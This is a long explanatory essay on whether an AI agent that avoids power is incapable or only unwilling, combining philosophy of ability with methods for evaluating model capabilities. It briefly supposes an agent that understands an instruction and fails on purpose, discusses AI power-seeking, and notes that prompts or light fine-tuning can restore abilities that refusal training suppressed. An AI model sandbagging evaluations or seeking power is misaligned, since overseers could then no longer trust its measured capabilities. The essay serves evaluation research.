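# Could an agent that declines power acquire it? Capability, propensity and the test for a handicapped agent

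## Why it matters whether an agent that declines power could have it

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that trades commodities or one that runs a company's servers. Designers can give an agent a goal that rules out gaining power. Power here means control over resources, options and other agents that would serve many different goals. Money and administrator access to a network are examples. An agent with such a goal will probably have little influence over the world, but nobody can tell from its record alone whether it could have had more.

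Capability is what an agent can do, whether or not it does it (philosophers call this ability). Propensity is what an agent tends to do when it is free to choose among things it can do. A handicapped agent is less capable than an otherwise similar agent because of its goal or design. An agent that never gains power may be handicapped, or it may be able to gain power but not inclined to.

Whether a power-averse agent could acquire power matters if thieves copy and retrain it, or if an operator tells it to take over a rival's accounts. If the agent was already capable, its goal was the main safeguard, and that safeguard is gone. If it was incapable, the thieves still have a good deal of work to do. The question also matters to developers, because if the prohibition makes the agent a worse planner, a competitor who leaves it out will have the better product.

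Much of the interest in power comes from the argument that it is a useful means to other ends. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, observed that resources, better technology and self-preservation would help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different aims would often have reason to pursue them. Thorstad disputes the argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and describes its core as the claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. The argument doesn't require an agent to crave power. In the supply-chain example of *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an AI system keeps its options open because that is an effective way to run a supply chain. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the possibility that developers who actively try may not find it very hard to train advanced systems not to seek power in unintended ways. If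 they succeed, someone will have to find out whether the result is a capable agent that leaves power alone or a weaker agent.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. More of a capability never hurts, so the paper models the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's level of the capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises as θ passes b, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. An agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. For example, a very cautious agent refuses good bets and a reckless one takes terrible ones. Success then requires θ, now the agent's level of the propensity, to lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit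 u, and the chance becomes A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where A is a scaling factor that brings the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, so that excess does no harm, this reduces to the capability formula.

One of their examples is an AI system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. A run of failures to gain power is ambiguous in a similar way, because the agent may lack the skill the task requires, or its appetite for power may be below the lower limit.

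Experimenters can separate capability from propensity by holding one of them fixed. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) holds capability fixed by giving a language model two simulated tools that complete the same task, one safe and one harmful. The model's choice between them reflects its propensity and hardly depends on its capability. The test for a handicapped agent needs to hold propensity fixed instead, by making the agent willing to acquire power and then checking whether it can.

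Regulators have begun to ask about both capability and propensity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice for AI models requires providers to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, and always to assess the risk of losing control of it. Both matter because, according to *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark that puts a model in charge of computer systems and measures its propensity to seek power, loss of control can follow when a capable model also has that propensity. An auditor who finds no such propensity still wants to know how capable the model is of gaining power.

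*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This makes capability measurable, unlike vaguer notions of intelligence. But for an agent that declines power, the result depends mostly on the protocol. If the agent is left to its own goal, its measured capability to gain power is zero. The interesting protocols change something, and people disagree about what they may change before the result is no longer about the same agent.

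### The strong orthogonality thesis and the payment test

The orthogonality thesis gives an initial reason to doubt that a goal of declining power would make an agent less capable. In Bostrom's version, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an agent with a foolish or repellent goal can still be highly intelligent.

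This leaves open the possibility that a brilliant agent with a strange goal could exist but would need a contorted design. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment theory, states a strong form that rules this out. The strong orthogonality thesis holds that building an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than pursuing the goal. The agent needs to answer the factual questions of how much of the desired outcome a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces a lot of it. The thesis applies to tractable goals, meaning those for which a feasible amount of computation can find good policies.

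Arbital's test for whether a goal is tractable is to imagine paying people to achieve it. Suppose aliens credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips, and they would keep growing food in the meantime. So an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake should be able to do at least as well as a paid one. Some other goals fail the test. No payment would help anyone make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, or make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe (a scrambled code computed from a full description of it) equal zero.

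The orthogonality thesis could be false. An agent might be able to keep its goal of making paperclips only if a blind spot hid from it that paperclips are pointless. In that case, an agent without the blind spot that was paid to make paperclips would outthink it. Arbital therefore counts only the search for actions in the outside world as part of a goal's difficulty. Any extra difficulty in staying loyal to the goal, or in building successors that share it, would be evidence against the thesis. So if an agent that declines power is handicapped, a defender of the thesis cannot excuse the handicap by saying that aversion to power is a hard goal to keep.

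The goal "never gain power" is tractable by this test. If aliens paid people for every year in which they gained no power, most of us could collect the money with very little planning, since sitting still would nearly be enough. An agent with this goal can pursue it extremely well, yet it would score low on any measure of influence because it ends with no fortune, no allies and no control over anyone. This is consistent with the strong thesis, which concerns how well an agent achieves its own goal, not how much influence it gains.

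A small goal doesn't necessarily forbid gaining power. Bostrom points out that an agent told to make just 32 paperclips might gather resources without end to keep checking that it had made 32, if it lost nothing by checking. A prohibition on gaining power prevents this, provided it covers power gained for checking. A useful agent also has a job as well as a prohibition. "Trade at a profit and never dominate the market" takes more thought than sitting still, but paid human traders manage it, so the combined goal passes the test too.

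In the discussion below Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the 99% confidence stated there in the strong thesis. He raised the possibility that systems which simply want to expand their own influence have a basic advantage, because any other system must keep spending effort to stop internal processes from proliferating for their own sake. An agent averse to power would then have to spend effort that a power-hungry agent would not. In a toy model from the same discussion, two projects race while their productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two, and the project with a 5% handicap has roughly a 48% chance of coming out ahead. The disadvantage grows over a longer contest or with more competitors.

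### Two questions about the same agent

The strong thesis raises the question of whether an agent that wants little power pursues that goal as well as a paid agent would. The counterfactual test for a handicap is whether that same agent could gain power if someone instructed it to, fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples or rewards), or gave it a different goal.

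People easily confuse the payment test with the counterfactual test because both involve imagining a change of motive. In the payment test, we imagine paying ordinary people to pursue the agent's goal, and we learn how hard that goal is to achieve. In the counterfactual test, we imagine changing the agent's own motive, which may tell us what it can do in pursuit of something it does not want.

An agent can pursue its goal well without being able to acquire power. Suppose a policy scores 1 if the agent gains no power under it and 0 otherwise. A program that does nothing scores 1, and so does a strategist that sees every opening for power and passes it by. Both get the maximum score, but only the strategist could take power on request. A high score for making paperclips would be evidence of broad skill, because making a great many of them takes factories, materials and planning. Avoiding power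 takes almost no skill, so success at it is evidence of almost no other ability.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents can exist. Arbital's version says that at least one possible agent has the goal in question, and grants that particular designs may be unable to hold particular goals. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis, notes that one can always make an agent less intelligent, so the substantive claim is that highly intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist. The thesis therefore implies that a highly intelligent agent that declines power is possible, but it doesn't establish whether the agent being tested is highly intelligent.

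An agent can also be worse than a paid human at pursuing its goal and still be able to acquire power. An assistant might aim never to gain power but be bad at noticing when it has some. If its users handed it their passwords, then their budgets, then their hiring decisions, it would acquire power despite its aim.

The counterfactual test aims to change what an agent is trying to do without changing its ability. *General purpose intelligence* describes a simple case of this, a person with a gun to their head who will work hard at almost any task the gunman sets. But this method depends on the victim wanting to live. An agent whose only final goal is to gain no power has no use for a bribe and may not mind a threat, so experimenters have to use instructions, further training or a replaced goal instead. Most of the later disputes begin with the possibility that any of these might change more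 than the agent's motive.

Wanting power only as a means is not much of a disadvantage in acquiring it. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* answers the objection that agents which want resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them. An agent that builds space probes to collect matter for paperclips must work out how to design a probe, gather the parts and lay rails for the cart that carries the titanium. Nearly all its thinking goes into those steps, and very little of it would change if the agent wanted the matter for its own sake. So an agent that gains power because someone asked it to need not do much worse than one that wants power for its own sake. But the argument rests on the assumption that the agent already plans about resources. An agent that has always avoided them may plan well in general but know nothing about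 how to gain control of a market or a network.

### Goals about results and goals about thought

Arbital makes one exception to the strong thesis, for goals that require a particular way of thinking and not just a result. Its example is "make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". Other writers set aside related cases. Bostrom remarks that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and *General purpose intelligence* excludes the goal "I want to be an idiot!"

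The goal "never gain power" restricts only results, so an agent that has it can still study power freely. It can predict a rival's bid for control, notice that one of its own plans would put it in charge, and drop the plan. The goal "never think about power" would rule out this reasoning. A trading agent with that goal could not foresee a competitor's takeover of the market, and might take over the market itself without recognising it. Because this agent is handicapped by design, its failures are not evidence against the strong thesis.

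In practice, the line between limiting results and limiting thought may be hard to keep. A developer who penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions control of a market may end up limiting what the model thinks about, even if the aim was only to limit results. A goal about results can also erode capability over time. Bostrom notes that when knowledge takes a lot of resources to acquire, an agent with little use for it may prefer to have less. He compares such an agent to the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that will never seek power has little reason to learn how to get it, so it may end up without that knowledge even though its goal permits it.

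### Three trading agents

In an invented example of the counterfactual test, three trading agents, A, B and C, each play 100 rounds in a simulated commodity market. Each has a goal that rules out cornering the market, which means buying so much of a good that it can dictate the price, and none of them ever does so. Experimenters then instruct the agents to corner the market. Afterwards they repeat the trial with copies fine-tuned a little for the task and with others fine-tuned a lot.

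| Successes in 100 rounds | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to its own goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On instruction | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| After light fine-tuning | 85 | 4 | 70 |
| After heavy fine-tuning | 90 | 88 | 90 |

All three agents pursue their original goal perfectly, so we can't distinguish them by asking whether they pursue it. Heavy fine-tuning doesn't distinguish them either, because it brings every agent to about 90.

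Agent A is unwilling, because it did the task once it was asked and training added little. This fits the view that an agent is able to do something if it would succeed on trying, though some would object that an ability the agent can never choose to use does not count. Agent B is unable, because it still scores close to zero after instruction and a little training. Its score of 88 after heavy fine-tuning looks like the result of learning a new skill.

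Agent C is the disputed case. When experimenters told it to succeed, it did so in only 5 of 100 attempts, but after a small amount of training it succeeded in 70 of 100. It may already have had the skill, and the instruction failed to elicit it. It may have had most of the skill and learned the rest in training. Or it may have understood the instruction and failed on purpose.

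## The view that an agent is able if it would succeed on trying

Agent A cornered the market in most rounds once someone told it to, so it is natural to conclude that it could have done so all along. This conclusion rests on the view that an agent is able to do something if it would succeed on trying. Philosophers developed this view for people, mostly in debates about free will. David Hume gave an early version in 1748, when he described liberty as the power to move if we choose to move and to stay still if we choose to stay still. He thought that everyone has this power except prisoners in chains.

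### Moore's "could"

The modern discussion starts with G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912). Moore was examining the theory that an action is right if the agent could have done nothing else with better consequences, so he had to explain what else an agent could have done. He answered that an agent could have done whatever he would have done if he had chosen to.

Much of Moore's case rests on ordinary speech. He remarked that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five minutes, though he did neither. Similarly, cats can climb trees and dogs can't, even when no cat is climbing. "Would have, if he had chosen" is a good account of the difference. Moore would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but he would not have run two miles in five minutes even if he had chosen to.

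An agent can have abilities in this sense even if it is certain never to choose to use them. Moore was replying to the argument that nobody could ever have acted differently because everything has a cause. He said that even if everything does have a cause, it may still be true that a person would have acted differently if he had chosen differently. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) makes a similar point about a lump of sugar, which can be soluble even if the course of events guarantees that it will never get wet. For the same reason, an agent whose goal guarantees that it will never try to gain power may still be able to gain it.

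Moore left open whether the agent could have chosen differently. Later critics, most famously Keith Lehrer, objected that a person who cannot bring himself to choose an act is unable to do it.

### The conditional analysis

Moore's view is the first version of the conditional analysis. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, states it as follows: S can φ if and only if, if S were to choose to φ, S would φ. Here S is an agent and φ is any act. Many later defenders replaced choosing with trying:

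S can φ ⟺ (S tries to φ □→ S φs)

The symbol □→ stands for "if the first were true, the second would be true". On the standard account, we evaluate such a statement by considering the possible situation where S tries to φ and everything else is as close as possible to how it actually is. If S succeeds there, S is able to φ.

Defining ability in terms of choosing caused trouble because people do many things without first choosing to, and stopping to choose can spoil a skilled performance. A definition in terms of trying is easier to defend because trying need not be a separate mental event before the action. Kittle treats Brian O'Shaughnessy's account of trying as representative. On that account, trying to do something means intentionally doing whatever one thinks it requires, for just that purpose.

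On this account, someone who acts as if they are trying but means to fail isn't trying, so their failure doesn't show that they lack the ability. An agent's abilities also depend on what it knows. A person who doesn't know the combination of a safe can try to open it by guessing, but would almost certainly fail. By the conditional analysis they can't open the safe, even though their fingers could turn the dial to the right numbers.

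Roderick Chisholm loosened the analysis so that S counts as able to φ even if S would φ only when trying to do something else, ψ. For example, a trader who only tries to please her customers may end up with most of the market. In Chisholm's sense she could dominate the market, even if she would fail in a deliberate attempt. People often gain power this way, so anyone who asks whether an agent could gain power needs to say whether they mean on purpose.

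### Skill as a disposition

The conditional analysis describes what would happen if an agent tried, but not what about the agent makes this true. Gilbert Ryle suggested in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that a skill is a disposition, a standing property that shows under certain conditions, as a glass's fragility shows when something strikes it.

Ryle noticed that some dispositions show themselves in many different ways. A hard object resists bending, makes a sharp sound when you hit it, and hurts you if you walk into it. Skills show themselves in even more ways. A soldier who hits the bull's-eye once may have been lucky. If he is a marksman, his later shots will land on or near the bull's-eye even when the wind picks up or the target moves, and he can advise the soldier next to him on allowing for the wind.

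This helps to tell a skill from a trick. Suppose someone has memorised a sequence of trades that happens to corner the copper market. The same sequence will probably fail in the wheat market, and it will fail with copper too if a rival does something unexpected. A skilled trader would adapt to the new market or to the rival's move.

Ryle also observes, in a passage that Vetter and Jaster quote, that people who know how to fish or play chess tend to do it correctly, efficiently or successfully. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* distinguishes philosophers who follow Moore, for whom an ability is a disposition to do what one intends, from those who follow Ryle, for whom it is a disposition to succeed in what one does.

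Success on its own is too easy a condition to meet. The sprinter Usain Bolt can't run 100 metres in under five seconds, but if he did, he would have succeeded in doing so, and so by this condition he has the ability. Asking instead what would happen if he tried avoids the problem, because he would take nearly twice as long.

### Seat, shape and situation

Ernest Sosa, whose theory of knowledge is built on the idea of competence, describes competences in *Judgment and Agency* (2015) as dispositions to succeed when one tries. Gómez Alonso (2021), in *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, explains that a complete competence has three parts: the seat, which is the agent's innermost competence; the shape, which is the agent's overall internal state at the time; and the situation, which is the external circumstances.

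Sosa illustrates this with driving. A good driver's competence has its seat in her brain, nerves and body, and she keeps it while she is asleep or drunk. To drive well, she must also be in good shape, which means awake, sober and alert. Her situation must be suitable too, with a decent road surface and enough light. If she crashes after drinking a bottle of wine, she was in bad shape, but the seat of her competence may be as good as ever.

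It isn't obvious whether an agent's goals belong to the seat, the shape or the situation. They are inside the agent, so they aren't part of the situation. Goals that last for years and have their basis in the brain, as driving skill does, seem to belong to the seat, while goals that come and go like tiredness seem to belong to the shape.

However, Sosa defines competence by what happens when one tries. Goals determine whether one tries at all, so they fall outside seat, shape and situation, which determine whether the attempt succeeds. Suppose the driver vows never to overtake another car. She becomes very unlikely to try, but her eyesight, reflexes and judgement of distance are unchanged, and she would overtake just as well if she did try.

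In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa discusses a competitive archer who has almost no choice about what to attempt. When his turn comes, he has to shoot, however tired he is and whatever the distance and light. His skill, shape and situation still determine how competent he is at that moment. So we can assess an agent's competence even when the decision to try was not really the agent's own.

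A goal can still reduce an agent's competence over time, as in Bostrom's comparison with the sea squirt. If the driver keeps her vow for twenty years, she may lose her feel for the speed of oncoming traffic. She would then overtake badly if she tried, so on the conditional view her goal has made her less able. But a driver who has kept her skill and has no wish to overtake is as able as anyone.

### Masks and finks

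The simple conditional has counterexamples, and dispositions illustrate them well. A glass packed in styrofoam won't break if you hit it, but it is still fragile because its structure hasn't changed. The packing is a mask, something that stops a disposition from showing without removing it.

A fink removes or adds a disposition at the moment someone tests for it. Suppose an electrician fits a live wire with a safety device that cuts the current as soon as anyone touches it. A different device could switch on a dead wire at the first touch. In either case, touching the wire is a poor way to find out whether it was live beforehand.

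Abilities can be masked too. A gymnast would fall over if she tried a handstand on a shaky boat, but nobody thinks she loses the ability when she steps aboard and regains it on the quay. The philosophers Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin conclude that abilities are dispositions. Fara's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities, is that an agent has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if she has the disposition to do A when, in those circumstances, she tries to. On this view, a gymnast on a boat can still have the ability to do a handstand, just as a packed glass can still be fragile.

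Vihvelin holds that an ability is a disposition or a bundle of dispositions. Unlike Fara, she explains dispositions with a conditional, adapted from David Lewis. Roughly, Lewis asks what would happen if the object were tested and kept its present internal properties long enough to respond. The wire with the safety device would give a shock if it stayed as it is now, so it counts as live.

A mask can also be inside the agent. Vetter and Jaster give the example of drunkenness. A drunk gymnast still has the mechanism that produces her handstands, and the alcohol only stops it from working for a while. This extension is useful, but internal masks are harder to identify than styrofoam packing because we can't simply remove them and inspect the agent.

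Randolph Clarke objects that Fara and Vihvelin have described something other than ability. Suppose something would stop me whenever I tried to act, and I have no control over whether it is there or whether it stops me. Clarke argues that in an ordinary sense I may well be unable to act, even if I still have the underlying capacity.

### General and specific ability

Clarke's objection is much weaker once we distinguish general ability from specific ability. A tennis player standing at the service line with a racket and a ball has the specific ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. If she is miles from a court and has no racket, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general ability she acquired through training.

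Kittle discusses a case from Ann Whittle in which Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim, but he lacks the specific ability to save the child, and it would be absurd to blame him for not doing so. Clarke seems to be right about the specific ability, while Fara and Vihvelin are right about the general one.

Some general abilities also cover a wider range of conditions than others. For example, one tennis player may be able to serve well in any weather, while another may be able to do so only in still air on a well-kept court.

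Which kind of ability matters depends on why we are asking. An agent without network access may have the general ability to gain power but lack the specific ability to do so now. Someone deciding whether to connect it should care about the general ability, since the connection may supply the opportunity it lacks.

### One missed putt

J. L. Austin's "Ifs and Cans" (in *Philosophical Papers*, 1961) contains a famous counterexample to the conditional analysis. A golfer misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he couldn't have holed it, which seems wrong if he is a good golfer.

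A defender can answer that the analysis concerns specific ability, which the golfer lacked on this occasion, though he kept the general ability to hole putts like this one. This would not have satisfied Austin, who meant that he could have holed the putt in conditions exactly as they were. The answer also has an awkward consequence, which Vetter and Jaster illustrate with a coin that slips when you try to pick it up. If specific ability is incompatible with failure, you were unable to pick up the coin. It seems more sensible to accept that people sometimes fail at things they can do.

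Occasional success can be just as misleading about ability. Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and couldn't do it again.

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, avoids both problems by considering many situations. On her account, an agent has the ability to φ if and only if it φs in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to φ. Let R be the set of relevant situations in which the agent intends to φ, and let t be the proportion that counts as sufficient. If we simplify by treating R as finite, the agent has the ability when:

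(number of situations in R where the agent φs) / (number of situations in R) ≥ t

Suppose that our golfer would hole 85 of 100 short putts and that a beginner would hole 10. If t is 0.7, the golfer has the ability and the beginner doesn't. The golfer misses 15% of the time, so a single miss is ordinary. But if he missed five in a row, we should suspect that he has lost the skill or that something is wrong with his putter. The probability of five straight misses is 0.15⁵, or less than one in ten thousand, if the putts are independent.

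The same formula covers both general and specific ability, depending on how we choose R. For a general ability we include many different greens and kinds of weather, and for a specific ability we include only situations like the present one in the respects that matter.

Choosing the threshold t is harder. Vetter and Jaster point out that Bolt almost always fails when he tries to match his best time over 100 metres, but we still count him as able to run that fast, so t must be very low for a sporting record. But a pilot who lands safely on half of her attempts isn't able to land a plane in the sense that matters to passengers. Jaster lets the threshold vary with context, which fits how people talk about ability but leaves us to choose the number. If an agent needs to seize control of something only once, even a low success rate may be worth worrying about.

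Some abilities don't depend on trying to do the thing itself. A poet may get nowhere for months by trying to write a great line and then think of one in the shower. Jaster has a weaker version of her account that allows the agent to intend one thing and do another, as long as doing it counts as a success in response to the intention. This keeps the connection between what agents want and what they achieve, but it requires a judgement about which results count as successes.

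### "Unless something interferes"

Appealing to masks answers many counterexamples to the view, but it may also make the view trivial. Suppose an agent is able to do something if it would succeed on trying unless something interfered. A man who has never touched a piano tries to play a Beethoven sonata and produces only noise. A defender of the view could say that something interfered, because the man's fingers kept landing on the wrong keys. But if anything that leads to failure counts as interference, then every attempt either succeeds or meets with interference, and the view implies that every agent is able to do everything.

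The natural reply is to fix the normal conditions independently of the outcome. One of Sosa's definitions of competence refers to success in "appropriately normal conditions", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories that tie ability to what an agent does under an "independently specifiable" set of conditions. For a piano sonata, we might require that the piano is in tune, the light is good, and the player is awake and sober. We write this list before anyone plays, so when the man at the piano fails in these normal conditions, we can't add that his fingers should have landed on other keys.

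Writing the list in advance isn't enough, because the conditions on it could still supply the ability being tested. We could decide beforehand that the normal conditions for playing a sonata include a teacher who presses the player's fingers onto the right keys. This condition doesn't depend on the outcome either, but almost anyone would succeed under it. Similarly, a concrete block fitted with an explosive that goes off on impact will break when struck, but it isn't fragile. In Sosa's terms, the conditions can specify the shape and the situation but must not change the seat. Ten years of lessons would also enable the man to play the sonata, but they would do so by changing the seat, so his later success would not show that he could play it before.

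With both restrictions, the reply defeats the charge that everyone can do everything. People can still disagree about which conditions are normal, for instance about whether a good driver should be able to cope with ice. We can often avoid this dispute by describing the ability more precisely. In Kittle's example, Dina is able to drive a 16-seater minibus, to drive it along narrow, icy roads, and to do so one-handed. A less skilful driver might have only the first ability. Two people who disagree about whether ice is normal can still agree about how well that driver would do on it.

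The reply works less well for a philosopher who wants to define ability without presupposing it. Their list can't include the condition "nothing happens that is beyond the agent's power to overcome", because that condition relies on the idea of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether anyone can specify the conditions fully without some such idea. Someone who just wants to find out whether a particular agent can do a particular thing needs only a list of conditions for that task that both sides accept before the trial.

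The trading agents show why the list has to come first. Agent C mostly failed when experimenters instructed it to corner the market. Someone who thinks it had the ability all along should name what got in the way, such as a misunderstanding of the instruction, and describe a trial without that obstacle. If they name a new obstacle after each further failure, they could argue in the same way that the man at the piano can play Beethoven.

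## How the conditional view is applied to machine-learning models

A golfer can try to hole a putt, but it is less clear what trying would mean for a language model. A language model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A surrounding program uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Trying doesn't appear in this description, so anyone applying the conditional analysis to a model has to find a substitute for it.

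The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a replacement in 2024. They don't assume that models are agents. People ascribe abilities to many things that aren't agents, as when a meteorologist says that warm air can hold more moisture than cold air. Harding and Sharadin think the philosophy of human ability is useful for understanding models whether or not models are agents.

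### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They count everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking a token, any tools the model can use and any filter on its answers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same division, in which an evaluator describes a system's architecture, parameters and version separately from its settings, tools and how much computation it may use.

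The distinction helps with cases of masking, where something stops a disposition from showing without removing it. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, the filtered system can't give one, but the model inside it still has the ability, just as a glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile.

The division also affects the counterfactual test. A new instruction changes only the background conditions, so the test is still of the same model. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so on this view it produces a second model, whose success is at most indirect evidence about the first. Harding and Sharadin think this evidence is better if the fine-tuning took very little computation.

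### From one right answer to an ability

To test whether a model has an ability, we should ask it many questions and require reliable success, because a program that picks every token at random would occasionally answer a single question correctly. We should also use several prompts, because models are sensitive to wording. For example, many do better on a range of tasks if the prompt tells them to reason in steps.

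On one definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine-learning researchers mostly work with this definition, but it counts coincidences as abilities. They imagine a man who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries because he has seen every vase in the test before and remembers the labels. His score is no evidence that he could spot a new forgery.

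Language models can succeed by coincidence too. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that much of its success came from simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they built to make these rules give the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin exclude coincidences by adding a condition like the one in Moore's analysis. On their account, a model M is able to φ if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across the test questions:

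If the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ-ing, then M succeeds in φ-ing.

They call this "trying" for short and attach no importance to the word.

The definition is easy to satisfy because it requires only one suitable set of background conditions. A single successful prompt can show that a trading agent is able to corner a market. If a hundred prompts fail, the agent may still be able to do it, since the next prompt might work. Any conclusion that the agent is unable therefore relies on a search that evaluators chose to end without trying every prompt.

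### The 23 + 34 test

An explanation of behaviour is good if it lets us predict what would happen in slightly different circumstances. Harding and Sharadin turn this idea into a test. An output counts as directed at a task if it changes when we alter the input in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when we alter it in ways that don't.

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, but not when we write "plus" instead of "+". Now suppose the user first tells the model to answer 57 to everything. It gives the right answer again, but it will still say 57 when we replace 23 with 24. Or the user may ask for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and the model happens to pick 57, but its answer may change when we change only the wording.

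| Instruction before the sum | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Changes to 58 | Stays 57 | Yes |
| Answer 57 to everything | Stays 57 | Stays 57 | No |
| Give a random number from 50 to 60 | May change | May change | No |

Evaluators should use only changes that the model could meet in practice. For example, if everyone will question the model in English, it doesn't matter how it answers a sum translated into Finnish.

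We can test trading agents in the same way. Suppose one agent buys copper to corner the market and another buys it to fill a factory's orders. Their purchases may be identical for weeks. If we cancel the factory's orders, the second agent should stop buying and the first should carry on. If we change only the layout of the price reports, neither agent's purchases should change.

### Throwing out the non-attempts

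The conditional concerns what happens when a model tries, so runs in which it doesn't try can't count against it. Harding and Sharadin's protocol excludes those runs. Evaluators decide what counts as success, write many questions, and choose several sets of background conditions and a test for trying. They then run the model on every question under each set and discard every output that fails the test. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability.

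This could change the verdict on Agent C, which cornered the market in 5 of 100 rounds when told to. If it refused or traded aimlessly in 93 rounds and made a real attempt in the other 7, it succeeded in about 71% of its attempts, close to its 70% after light fine-tuning. We would then suspect that it already had the skill and that fine-tuning made it more willing. But if it made a real attempt in all 100 rounds, its success rate was 5%, and fine-tuning probably improved its skill.

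Agent C made only seven attempts, and they might all have come in rounds with weak rivals. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a model that tries to answer only a narrow range of questions.

The test for trying also excludes successes that come from an answer written into the prompt. Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison between two models should give each the prompts that suit it best, which could tempt an evaluator to include the answer. A trading agent whose prompt lists every purchase in order could corner the market by copying the list. But it would keep copying even if a rival did something unexpected, so it fails the test and the evaluator should not count its success.

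### Refusal training

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to refuse harmful requests. People compare the model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Harding and Sharadin hold that, for most abilities, this training makes a model try less often but doesn't make it do worse when it tries.

Suppose a model attempts 95 of every 100 requests for a phishing email and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, producing 76 usable emails. After refusal training, it attempts only 5 and still succeeds in 80% of them, producing 4. It now produces about 95% fewer usable phishing emails, but it is just as good at writing them.

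Harding and Sharadin point out that refusal training changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, and that the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. The ability to produce harmful answers therefore probably survives, though a small change could still damage it. Their better evidence is that a little more fine-tuning, or a cleverly written prompt, often brings the harmful answers back. A prompt doesn't retrain the model, so the ability must have been there already. They concede that a model which no prompt could induce to try might seem to have lost the ability, even if it would still succeed if it tried.

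The argument applies to only some agents that decline power. If developers first train a capable agent and then train it to leave power alone, it is like the model that refuses to write phishing emails. If the agent has avoided power since the start of its training, it may never have learned how to acquire it, in which case its refusals don't conceal an ability.

The distinction between trying and succeeding also explains why different prompts help in different ways. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a few worked examples at the start of a prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, while telling it to reason in steps raises its chance of success once it does. So an experimenter whose trading agent keeps failing should check whether it is really trying before choosing a new prompt.

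### Does "trying" already mean succeeding?

The behavioural test for trying depends on whether a model's answer changes, not on whether it is right. If a model counted as trying only when it succeeded, the analysis would be empty, because every model would trivially succeed whenever it tried. A model that always gives one more than the sum passes the test but gets every sum wrong. It answers 58 to "23 + 34", 59 to "24 + 34", and 58 again to "23 plus 34".

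We need to understand the task to know which changes matter. Replacing 23 with 24 in an addition problem matters because it changes the correct answer, however well the model adds. An evaluator can therefore list the changes that matter before seeing any answers, just as both sides can agree on the normal conditions for a piano sonata before anyone plays.

In practice, the test can misclassify incompetence as not trying. A model that is bad at multiplying long numbers may give a different wrong answer each time someone rewords the question, and so fail the second condition. Suppose that when 100 multiplication questions are reworded, the model gives the same right answer to 40, the same wrong answer to 10, and shifting wrong answers to the other 50. Its success rate is 40%, but discarding the 50 shifting answers as non-attempts raises it to 40 out of 50, or 80%. The definition isn't circular,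 but the evaluator has discarded only failures, so the score is too high. Harding and Sharadin sensibly advise trusting a result less when there are many discards, but this doesn't correct the bias.

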